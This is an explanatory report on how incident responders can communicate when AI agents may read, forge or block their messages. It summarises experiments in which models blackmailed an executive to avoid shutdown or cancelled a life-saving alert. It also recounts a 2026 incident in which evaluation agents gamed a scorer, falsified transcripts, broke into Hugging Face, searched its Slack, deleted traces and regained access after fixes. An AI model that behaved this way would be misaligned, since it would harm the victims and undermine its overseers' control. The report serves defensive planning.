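# Emergency coordination when an AI system may control the communication channels

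## What is the problem, and which terms does it need?

People responding to an emergency mostly coordinate over the chat, email and telephones they use every day. If an AI system is causing the emergency and has access to those channels, it may be able to read or block the responders' messages, or send false ones. AI labs face this problem most directly, because they run AI agents on the networks where their own staff work. An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task with little human supervision.

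In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI lab finds in the access logs late on a Friday that the lab's agents have administrator rights over the company's chat system. Nobody remembers granting them. The engineer cannot tell how long the agents have had these rights, whether they have used them, or what else they can access. Before morning, the lab must reach its executives, who alone can order a shutdown that would halt much of the company's work. It must also reach its cloud provider, which can cut off machines the lab may no longer control, and a government agency, which can warn others.

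In an ordinary incident, the engineer would open a chat channel, add a dozen people and paste in the logs. Doing that now could show the agents the evidence and the plan for stopping them. Email and video calls may be no safer if they depend on the same company login, and the executives' phone numbers are stored in a directory on the same network.

### What an adversary can do to a channel

Administrator rights over a chat system may give their holder three separate powers, each of which harms responders in a different way. *Responders* are the people who investigate, contain and end an incident, whichever organisation they work for.

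An adversary that can read the channel learns what responders know and plan to do, and can act before they do. If a message says that access ends at eleven, the agents know they have until eleven to act. In *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) warns of a similar risk with human attackers, who may change tactics before the response is complete if a company discloses too much during an attack.

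Blocking stops people from learning of the emergency or agreeing on a response. People can tell that messages are being blocked when all communication stops. But if only the message to the executive who can order a shutdown is blocked, the sender may assume the executive is asleep.

An adversary that can forge or alter messages can use the responders' own authority against them. For example, it could send a note in the security chief's name saying that the alert was a false alarm. Changing one server name in a genuine order might work just as well.

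An adversary who can read, alter, forge or block messages on a channel can't necessarily do all four. Someone who taps a telephone line can often listen without being able to change what is said, and jamming a radio doesn't reveal what is said on it. Responders therefore need to ask what the suspected agents could do to each channel, which is more useful than asking whether the channel is "safe". If the agents can only read a channel, responders may still be able to use it to call people into a meeting room, but they shouldn't use a channel for a shutdown order if the agents can forge messages on it.

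### Terms for channels and messages

Security engineers have a term for protection against each of these powers. *Confidentiality* means outsiders cannot read a message, *availability* means the message gets through, and *integrity* means outsiders cannot alter or forge it. *Authentication* means establishing that a person or message is what it claims to be. Chat users rarely think about authentication because the software handles it and shows a colleague's name beside each message. That name is only as reliable as the list of accounts behind it, and in the Friday case the agents administer the list.

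Encryption solves only part of this problem. It hides a message in transit, but the message has to be readable at each *endpoint*, the device or account at either end of the channel. An agent that controls an executive's laptop can read and write messages there without breaking any encryption. Encryption also doesn't get a blocked message through.

An *in-band channel* depends on the systems under suspicion, while an *out-of-band channel* shares no accounts, devices or networks with them. A second messaging app is still in-band if staff open it on their work laptops with the company login, even if its encryption is good. In the Friday case, a call between two personal phones over the public mobile network is out-of-band, as long as neither phone holds a company account and the engineer has the number on paper. The same call would become in-band if suspicion spread to the mobile network. Engineers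 call it a *common-cause failure* when several supposedly separate channels fail because they all depend on the same thing, such as a login system.

A *PACE plan* is an ordered list of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels, with rules for moving from one to the next. A *standing order* is an instruction that people agree on beforehand and that takes effect when a stated trigger occurs, without a new message.

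### Where the usual response plan assumes a trusted channel

Organisations already have a model for handling security incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a standard reference in the United States. It divides the work into six functions. Govern, identify and protect cover preparation, and detect, respond and recover make up the response. Lessons from any function feed back into all the others. When the previous version came out in 2012, organisations usually finished with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so a reserve channel may have to carry far more than a first alarm.

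In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents. It sorts ten voluntary practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Nelson and colleagues have no separate reporting function and put that work under respond and recover. The table below groups the tasks they describe by the five stages.

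| Stage | What responders do | What they need from their channels |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Write plans, assign roles and authority, hold exercises | Plans and contact lists stay private and unaltered |
| Detect | Monitor systems, analyse alerts, declare an incident | Alerts, log findings and tickets reach the right people intact |
| Respond | Investigate, contain the incident, remove its causes | Staff, leaders and suppliers can agree on actions; records stay private and accurate |
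| Recover | Check backups, restore systems, confirm that they work | Everyone with a task learns the plan and who has authorised what |
| Report | Notify partners, regulators, police and the public | Recipients get the notice and have reason to believe it |

The dependence is easiest to overlook during detection. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly sending log data to a relatively small number of servers, and suggest that certain alerts should open tickets automatically. This is sensible against most threats, but whoever controls the ticketing system can close a ticket before anyone reads it, so the response never starts. Nelson and colleagues do ask organisations to watch their security tools for tampering, protect the confidentiality and integrity of incident records, and share information "securely". They accept a paper logbook as one way to keep those records, but do not mention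 out-of-band channels.

Government bodies have noticed that the model fits AI badly, though not specifically for this reason. Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, considers frameworks such as SP 800-61 inadequate for situations specific to AI, including abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It fears that an organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches will shut down more than it needs to. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists an update of SP 800-61 among areas for future work. In its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST had planned separate work on attacks against AI systems and on AI misuse and malfunction. The Friday case involves both areas, because it looks like a malfunction, but whether the lab can trust its own chat is a cybersecurity question.

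### Control incidents, cyber incidents and loss of control

The October guidance also supplies the main term for what has happened at the lab, an "SI control incident". The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI. NIST, NSA and CISA define the term as an incident in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures set to define the agents' task or to keep them under human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and the actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside the organisation. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, described such incidents more loosely as actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". Its examples were agents that bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data to unauthorised systems, or break in through vulnerabilities they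 discover.

Here, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the organisation running the agent nor any adversary directed it. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. They call an event a "near-miss" if it did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

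The Friday case could fall under any of these headings. If the agents gave themselves the administrator rights, the lab has a control incident. If a careless employee granted the rights and the agents never used them, it is probably a near-miss. If an outsider planted an instruction, the lab has an intruder. At eleven at night the engineer does not know which of these happened, and has to choose a channel before finding out.

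Under the US legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use, an ordinary cyber incident is an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate security policy. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish the two kinds of incident by the AI system's role. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cyber incident. One event can be both, as when agents break into another company's computers without being instructed to. A control incident can also fall outside computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

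*Loss of control* is more serious, and definitions of it vary. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcomes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, includes the consequences in its definition: human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. A 2025 US congressional bill, as summarised by the Institute for Security and Technology, has a broader definition that would include an AI system operating beyond its intended scope.

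 By that standard the Friday case might already qualify.

For planning, it is more useful to define loss of control narrowly, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Whether people can act in time depends partly on communication. Every off-switch at the lab and its cloud provider may work, but if the people with authority over the switches cannot reach or believe one another for two days, the agents can keep operating during that time. Control incidents have happened, including one at OpenAI in July 2026, but loss of control in this sense remains a fear. Nobody has settled at what point between the two an emergency begins. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control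 over resources before anyone detects it.

### Why plans for outages and intruders fall short

Most organisations that keep a backup channel keep it for outages. CISA advises service providers to establish and regularly test backup methods, including out-of-band ones, for when primary systems are "degraded or compromised". For outages without a malicious cause, it recommends openness by default, with frequent time-stamped updates on a single status page. Even a plain outage can confuse the people handling it. When the internet company Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, its status page went down too, and its responders at first misidentified the cause. The security executive Denis Calderone, quoted in *Avoid “PR Spin” in IT/OT Outages, CISA Advises* (Alger, 2026), attributes the mistake partly to a breakdown in communication.

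An outage blocks messages regardless of what they say, so when a backup line works during a power cut, people can generally believe what they hear on it. With an adversary in the system, a channel may be working only because the adversary finds it useful. If everyone relies on a single status page, a forger can mislead them all by changing that page.

A human intruder is a much closer comparison, and most practical advice on protected channels comes from that setting. An intruder usually has to steal access, which can leave traces, but the lab's agents may hold legitimate access that staff gave them for their work, so there may be no break-in to find. They may also have read the response plan, if it is stored with the documents they search every day. The suspected agent may also be running as many copies, which could watch every channel at once and carry on after responders stop one. NIST,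 NSA and CISA tell organisations to map and restrict the routes agents could use to duplicate a model or run it unmonitored.

Some of this now applies to human intruders too. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The attackers used the same methods as before, but with greater speed and scale. These were not control incidents, because people directed the agents, but a responder might not be able to tell that in the first hour.

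None of this shows that the lab's agents are hostile, and they may never have opened a message. But if they have, the engineer would alert them by asking about it over the company chat. A needless phone call would do much less harm than alerting them or shutting everything down needlessly, so the case for moving to another channel early is stronger than the case for switching everything off.

### Who has to plan

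Labs will often be the first to know about an incident, and they can stop their own agents. Somani and colleagues want labs to set out how staff should escalate an alarm, and to practise doing it. Governments can warn many organisations at once and may have powers that labs lack. Somani and colleagues ask them to agree on a shared definition of loss of control, consider mandatory reporting, and open disclosure channels for lab employees. *Operators* are the organisations that run infrastructure or services the incident may affect, such as cloud providers, grid companies and hospitals. An operator may have only minutes to decide whether to disconnect a system based on a warning from someone it doesn't know.

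NIST still lists coordination and responsibilities across the developers, deployers and users of AI models as a matter to clarify. Even if these responsibilities were clear, it would not be enough for each party to prepare separately. An engineer may have a personal phone that the AI agents cannot access, but it achieves little if the cloud provider's night desk cannot verify who is calling.

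## Could an AI system get into the channels its responders use?

An AI agent could reach responders' messages in three ways. The easiest is to use access that staff give it for its work, such as permission to read email. Evidence of agents misusing such access comes mainly from simulations. An agent could also steal credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and software use to log in. In July 2026, AI agents used stolen credentials to enter a company's internal chat. The hardest way is to break into the telephone or cloud company that carries the messages, and no incident described in this report involved an AI agent taking over such a company.

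### Access that staff grant

An assistant that summarises a mailbox has to read it, and one that answers routine mail can write in its owner's name. If it also sorts incoming messages, it could hide a warning. An assistant that takes meeting notes hears everything on a call, and it may automatically join a call on the calendar even if responders arranged it to discuss the assistant. Together these permissions would let an AI system read, forge and block messages, and staff grant them one at a time for ordinary reasons. A lab that checks every permission it has given its own agents might still overlook an outside product that connects to the lab's messages.

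Responders also bring AI tools into an incident on purpose. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, used AI agents to analyse an attacker's logs. It ran the agents on its own machines, partly to keep the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company.

An AI assistant in a chat app can leak messages even if it isn't trying to. In *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, the security company PromptArmor tested AI agents used through apps such as Slack and Telegram. An outsider who could influence what an agent wrote could use a convenience feature of the app to extract a user's data without anyone clicking on anything. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram. The test had a human attacker in mind and concerned only confidentiality, but it means that responders should remove AI assistants from an emergency chat even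 if they trust the underlying model.

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Lynch, Wright and colleagues published at Anthropic in June 2025, examines what a model might do on its own with access to company email. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the main experiment, the model managed email for a fictional firm and had a harmless business goal. While reading the firm's email, it came across an executive's plan to shut it down and replace it that afternoon, as well as messages revealing that the same executive was having an extramarital affair. The model could send email without approval, and the researchers counted how often it threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped the plan.

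Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models did so much less often. Telling the models not to behave this way lowered the rates but did not bring them to zero. Nobody had told the models to look for threats to themselves. They found the plan while working and acted before the deadline. The engineer in the Friday case has to worry about the same behavior when choosing where to write.

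In another variant, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and an automatic alert was about to summon help. The model could cancel alerts, an ability the researchers had explained as a way to deal with false alarms. Most of the models cancelled this alert in at least some runs, knowing that the executive would probably die. The researchers described this setup as even more contrived than the first. It is still the closest experiment to the case in which an AI system blocks a call for help, and a company might plausibly let an AI system cancel alerts to cut down on nuisance alarms.

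The obvious objection is that the scenarios were artificial. The researchers had removed most of the milder options, and they put the plan and the affair into a handful of emails where a model could hardly miss them. A real mailbox holds thousands of messages, and a real assistant could usually raise an objection with somebody. Lynch and colleagues accepted this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), argued more generally that much research on scheming by AI models relies on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions and too readily describes the models in terms of human motives.

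Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only acting out the story it thought the researchers wanted. It also makes good results harder to interpret, because a model may behave well only when it recognises the test.

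Later results are better. Gomez ran the blackmail scenario on ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025) and found an average rate of about 39% without countermeasures. The rate fell to about 1% when the model could report its concern to an independent reviewer who was certain to pause the decision. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and the Claude models after it did not blackmail anyone in this test. The original percentages therefore describe models from early 2025 and are not a reliable estimate of what a current assistant would do. The original tests still show that a model can read ordinary office email, recognize a plan to stop it, and use the same email account to resist.

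### Stolen credentials: how agents reached Hugging Face's chat

The real intrusion of July 2026 began during a test at OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym, which evaluates how well a model can exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments designed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

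OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They did not have to break in, because OpenAI had given them credentials. In one early note, an agent asked any other agent that had a certain missing file to upload it. By late May some agents had also gained forbidden access to the internet, and an internal team noticed both this and the notes. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

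The agents' activity overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still did not realise that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not suggest that the agents had interfered with any staff messages. The people who had noticed the problem had working channels to the people who could act on it, but the warning still did not get across.

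On 8 July agents in a new set of ExploitGym runs found another way to leave messages on the internal package server. Within a few hours, more than 50 had joined in. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed parts of these on to other agents.

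The agents with impossible tasks were looking for a general way to get a passing score. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. On either account, nobody had instructed the agents to attack anyone, so this was a control incident under the NIST, NSA and CISA definition.

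The agents started with credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the public internet, and combined them with flaws in the company's systems. They had administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on one of the company's machines. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, enterprise messaging platform and VPN, the private network staff use to reach internal systems. They used the VPN credentials to connect an outside machine to that network, and they accessed the messaging platform.

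An intruder with those credentials can follow responders from one tool to another. If Hugging Face's staff had moved from the messaging platform to a second chat server reachable only through the VPN, they would still have been using an in-band channel.

### Did the agents see what responders wrote?

Some of what the agents did in the chat is known because they left data in public places. Eight researchers collected nearly a million web links that agents had created during the attack and decoded over 80,000 pieces of code from them. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, reports that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, its workplace chat, for information on their own evaluation. Agents also ignored Hugging Face's warnings that the data they were taking was sensitive. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched evidence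 from its own investigation, but it had not known about the links, which had been public for over two months. The account may still be incomplete, as OpenAI said at about the same time that its own inquiry could take several more months (听雨, 2026, *OpenAI失控Agent找DeepSeek、Kimi当外援！近百万条作案短链曝光*).

The published evidence does not settle whether the agents read anything that Hugging Face's responders wrote about the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but does not mention staff messages. Eleven days later, the company wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the evaluation. That passage, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*,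 does not show whether the agents read staff chat.

The dates suggest that any overlap was short. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests the 12th or 13th at the earliest. OpenAI says the credentials were stolen between the 11th and the 13th, and Wijk and colleagues found that traffic on the agents' message board dropped sharply towards the end of the 13th. Agents and responders may therefore have been in the same Slack for a day or two, or not at all, though even one day would have been long enough for the agents to read the responders' whole discussion.

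Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether the responders changed channels. It said they closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and improved their alerts so that a serious signal would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week. The company also called in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Replacing credentials would have shut the agents out of Slack if it covered every login they had taken, but it would not have revealed what they had already read. The company may have moved its responders to a reserve channel without disclosing it, since a public description would help the next intruder. The incident is good evidence that an agent can get into a company's chat, but it provides no tested example of how to carry on without that chat.

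### How the two companies found each other

For four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident, neither company knew that they were both dealing with it. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
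| 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads its responders to an ExploitGym run, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch; the companies match the two incidents; OpenAI blocks ExploitGym and cuts network access |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses the incident |
| 23 | By this date staff report that they have shut down all workloads using the research model's family, and OpenAI has locked down the models' weights |
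| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down a further checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family |

The enquiry of 17 July put the two companies in touch, but OpenAI was asking the wrong question: whether it was a victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates this contact to 16 July. If that date is right, the missed opportunity lasted a day longer. As late as 20 July, Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack to anyone, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

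The two companies made the connection almost by accident. OpenAI's responders had found the credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If the two security teams had compared such evidence on the 17th, they might have made the connection three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had found the server's name by then.

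The shared credentials were good evidence that both companies were looking at the same incident. They would not have reliably identified a caller, because the agents had them too, and someone who recited them might have been speaking for the intruder.

The shutdown took longer than the discovery. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Three days later, staff reported that every workload using the model's family was off, but one little-used checkpoint remained available until the 29th. OpenAI does not say that this checkpoint did any harm. But if responders had agreed to return to their usual channels as soon as the models were reported off, they would have returned six days too early. A plan should make the return depend on a search for remaining copies and credentials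 as well as on the first report of a shutdown.

### Telephone and cloud providers

An agent that broke into the company that carries the messages would gain access to many organisations at once, including some that have no AI agents of their own. States have spied through telephone companies, so a capable intruder can do it. Nothing in the July incident shows an AI agent doing so.

The July agents used cloud companies' services without taking over the companies themselves. They broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a base for their attack. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents also stored stolen material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that company's systems beyond the one account.

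Control of a customer's account may be enough, however. On 19 July agents gained the highest level of control over a group of machines that OpenAI rented in the cloud. They also obtained access tokens for the services that store its secrets and manage its cloud identities, and made settings changes that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI does not list staff chat or email among the systems they reached that day. But if a company keeps its reserve chat server in the same cloud account as its AI agents, an agent with this kind of control could read the server's data or switch the server off. The cloud provider's security would not prevent this, because the changes would appear to come from an authorised customer.

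The same reasoning applies to telephones. Many office telephones are programs that run on the company network and use the company login, so stolen credentials may be enough to interfere with them. Even a call between two personal phones is not private if somebody takes it beside a laptop with a meeting assistant listening. An agent might also imitate a caller's voice without any access to the network.

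### Has an AI system watched responders in order to evade them?

No case described here shows this. The agents that searched Hugging Face's Slack were looking for information about their test. OpenAI found that models had tried to erase or alter records of their own work, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, but the aim was to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI reports "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers".

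Some of the agents' behaviour could have looked like evasion to the people trying to stop them. After OpenAI closed the first message board in early July, agents opened another within days. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Neither step required any knowledge of what responders were planning. Agents that keep trying until something works will get around a partial fix whether or not they know that anyone made it. Swarm traces also documents attempts to delete traces at Hugging Face. These are harder to explain as persistence alone, since human investigators would rely on those traces. But the agents left nearly a million links in public, so any attempt to hide from investigators was a poor one.

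The evidence is weakest for the period after 13 July, which matters most here. Wijk and colleagues examined only the period up to that date, and their scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They therefore could not tell whether any agent followed the shutdown that began on 19 July. They also lacked a small part of the agents' communications and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of its own models for the later period.

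Agents have entered a company's chat in a real incident, and in a simulation, models have acted on news that they would be replaced, but nobody has documented both in one event. Combining the two would be a small step, because searching a company's chat for news of an investigation takes no more skill than searching it for details of a test.

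## What do responders do when a human intruder is listening?

Two criminal groups, Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, have repeatedly broken into companies' chat systems and then used them to follow the response to the attack. State hackers have read the email of officials whose job was to hunt hackers, and have broken into the telephone companies those officials might have used instead. Security teams have developed a way of responding to such intruders. It is the closest model for the Friday case, though parts of it assume an adversary who moves at human speed.

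### Intruders on the incident call

Lapsus$ was a loose group of extortionists, several of them juveniles, who attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. The group joined and monitored its victims' response channels, according to the *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts. In one case, the group took over a screen share and deleted resources while the victim watched.

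Microsoft (2022) tracked Lapsus$ during its attacks and saw the group delete victims' systems to set off the crisis response, then join the calls that followed. Microsoft thinks joining the calls showed the group what the victim knew and gave it a place to make extortion demands. When Lapsus$ gained full control of a company's cloud account, it redirected all incoming and outgoing mail to an account of its own and removed every other top-level administrator. The company's staff then had no private email and no way to log in and fix it.

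Lapsus$ was easy to notice because it announced its attacks on social media, but the Board found that most victims of its destructive attacks learned of them only after the damage. Some then moved to out-of-band channels so that the intruders could no longer watch or taunt them. Microsoft advised responders to look out for uninvited attendees and to confirm by sight or voice who was on a call.

Scattered Spider has used the same access more discreetly. *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), an advisory by the FBI and other US, Australian, British and Canadian agencies, reports that the group often searches Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of its intrusion. It also frequently joins response calls, probably to learn how the security team is hunting it and to prepare new ways in. Sometimes it attends under an identity it has created in the company's systems and backed with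 a fake social media profile, so a responder who looked up the unfamiliar name in the staff directory might well find it.

The FBI and its partners do not explain how victims spotted these attendees. The protections they recommend mostly cover logins, remote-access software and backups, and do not include a separate channel for responders. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives such a channel more weight and reports that highly effective organisations used one. It is hard to tell how much the channel itself helped, because a company that prepares one has probably prepared in other ways too, and because some victims declined to take part in the review.

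### Officials' email and the telephone network

In the SolarWinds campaign, which the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, hackers hid malicious code in 2020 updates to Orion, a widely used network-management product. The Associated Press reported in March 2021 that the hackers had gained access to the email of Chad Wolf, then acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, and of cybersecurity staff whose work included hunting foreign threats. The government learned of the campaign only after FireEye, a security company, found it in December 2020. FireEye had been investigating a breach of its own systems after somebody registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's login.

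CISA then warned that the hackers were targeting the email of IT and incident-response staff, and told organisations to share their security plans out-of-band. Wolf and other senior officials switched to freshly wiped phones and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* also describes later activity in Microsoft's cloud login and office services. Organisations could not assume they were safe just because they had never used the affected versions of Orion. A security team that checked only for those versions might have gone on discussing the case in mailboxes the hackers could read.

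Ordinary telephone calls would have been a poor alternative for those responding to Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted nine US telecommunications companies as victims. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in January 2025 that the agency had first seen the hackers on federal networks, before it knew they were part of a campaign against telephone companies.

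In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and politicians to assume that others could intercept or manipulate their mobile communications, and to use end-to-end encrypted apps. Such apps protect what people say, but ordinary call records may still reveal that an investigation is under way. A burst of calls at midnight between a security chief, a chief executive and an outside forensics company would suggest that someone had found an intrusion. The government's public statements do not show that Salt Typhoon used its access to follow the investigation into itself.

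### The usual practice, step by step

Responders begin by assuming that the intruder reads email and chat, even if they can't prove it. *5 critical gaps in incident response planning*, by Fried and Toledo (2026), consultants at Google's incident-response business Mandiant, compares using company email during an intrusion to discussing a surprise party with the guest of honour standing behind you. CISA's 2021 response playbooks for federal agencies apply the same assumption even to small matters, such as contacting the user of a compromised computer, whom staff should telephone because an email might warn the intruder.

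Responders next move the discussion to an out-of-band channel. Fried and Toledo recommend one that staff use only for incidents, have tested, and can log into without the company's own login system. Microsoft advises that the arrangement should work for several days and that few people should have access to the plan. Since 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised organisations to keep crisis plans, including how staff will communicate without work email, on paper or offline. An intruder on the network cannot read or change a paper plan, and staff can still use it if the network is down.

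Meanwhile, the old channels should look normal, because an intruder who searches for talk of an investigation may also notice if the security team goes quiet. Responders keep answering routine messages and attending their usual meetings, and they don't invent dramatic excuses for being busy. CISA's playbooks also warn against sending an intruder's software to a public analysis service, where the intruder might see that someone has found it.

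The rule against alerting the intruder also appears in AA20-245A, a 2020 advisory from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's summary (2020), responders should first collect logs and other evidence, then choose countermeasures that avoid tipping off the adversary. The full advisory lists common mistakes, including blocking the intruder's known servers too soon and resetting passwords before responders know how many accounts the intruder holds. An intruder can replace blocked servers cheaply and will probably have another password if one is reset.

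While the intruder remains unaware, responders try to find every way the intruder could get back in. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Lapsus$ and similar groups had created administrator accounts, registered their own devices to approve logins and used remote-access software. Changing the stolen password would not have removed any of these. Scattered Spider has also altered victims' login systems so that it could keep signing in after a password change, though the FBI has not seen this recently.

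Finally, responders remove all the access they have found in one coordinated operation. They disable accounts, end open sessions, replace keys, and delete the intruder's software and mail rules. If they spread this over a week, the intruder can use any remaining access to regain what they removed. Afterwards they watch for the intruder's return. One organisation that the Board studied reset every password in the company, and another made all employees log in again after restoring its internal tools.

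### Waiting or acting

Responders need time to map an intrusion, and the intruder stays active while they do. Waiting until they finish preserves surprise and makes the final removal more thorough. Acting early stops the harm but may leave the intruder with a foothold and a reason to hide it better.

Early action worked for Microsoft in March 2022. It was already investigating a compromised account when Lapsus$ publicly announced the break-in. Microsoft then responded more urgently and interrupted the group mid-operation. Its investigation found only one compromised account, so a hasty response could have missed little. Microsoft also had no need to hide that it knew about the intrusion, because Lapsus$ had already made it public.

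In a harder case, responders can compare the harm the intruder is likely to do while they wait with the harm that waiting is likely to prevent. The harm prevented is the fall in the chance of missing a foothold, multiplied by the harm a returning intruder would do. Suppose a return would cost a company $10 million, and another day's work would cut the chance of a missed foothold from 40% to 20%. The extra day is then worth $2 million. Waiting makes sense if the intruder is only reading mail and doing perhaps $100,000 of harm a day, but not if the intruder is copying customer records at a cost of $1 million an hour.

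These figures are invented, and real responders will have to guess at theirs. The gain from waiting also shrinks if the intruder is likely to discover the investigation during that day. Shutting systems down does harm too, and some companies can't estimate how much. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some victims did not know which systems they could safely take offline and had to update their inventories first, a delay that gave them none of the benefits of deliberate waiting.

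Responders might also choose a measure between the two extremes, such as taking one database offline for "maintenance" and leaving everything else alone. This protects the most valuable data, but a watchful intruder will become suspicious if it happens many times.

### What faster attacks change

The practice of waiting developed for intruders who take days. Fried and Toledo cite a median of six days between break-in and discovery in ransomware cases. Attackers who use AI agents can move much faster. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes intrusions that go from a first foothold to data theft within minutes, too fast for people alone to respond. Zorz quotes the security researcher Florian Roth, who observes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

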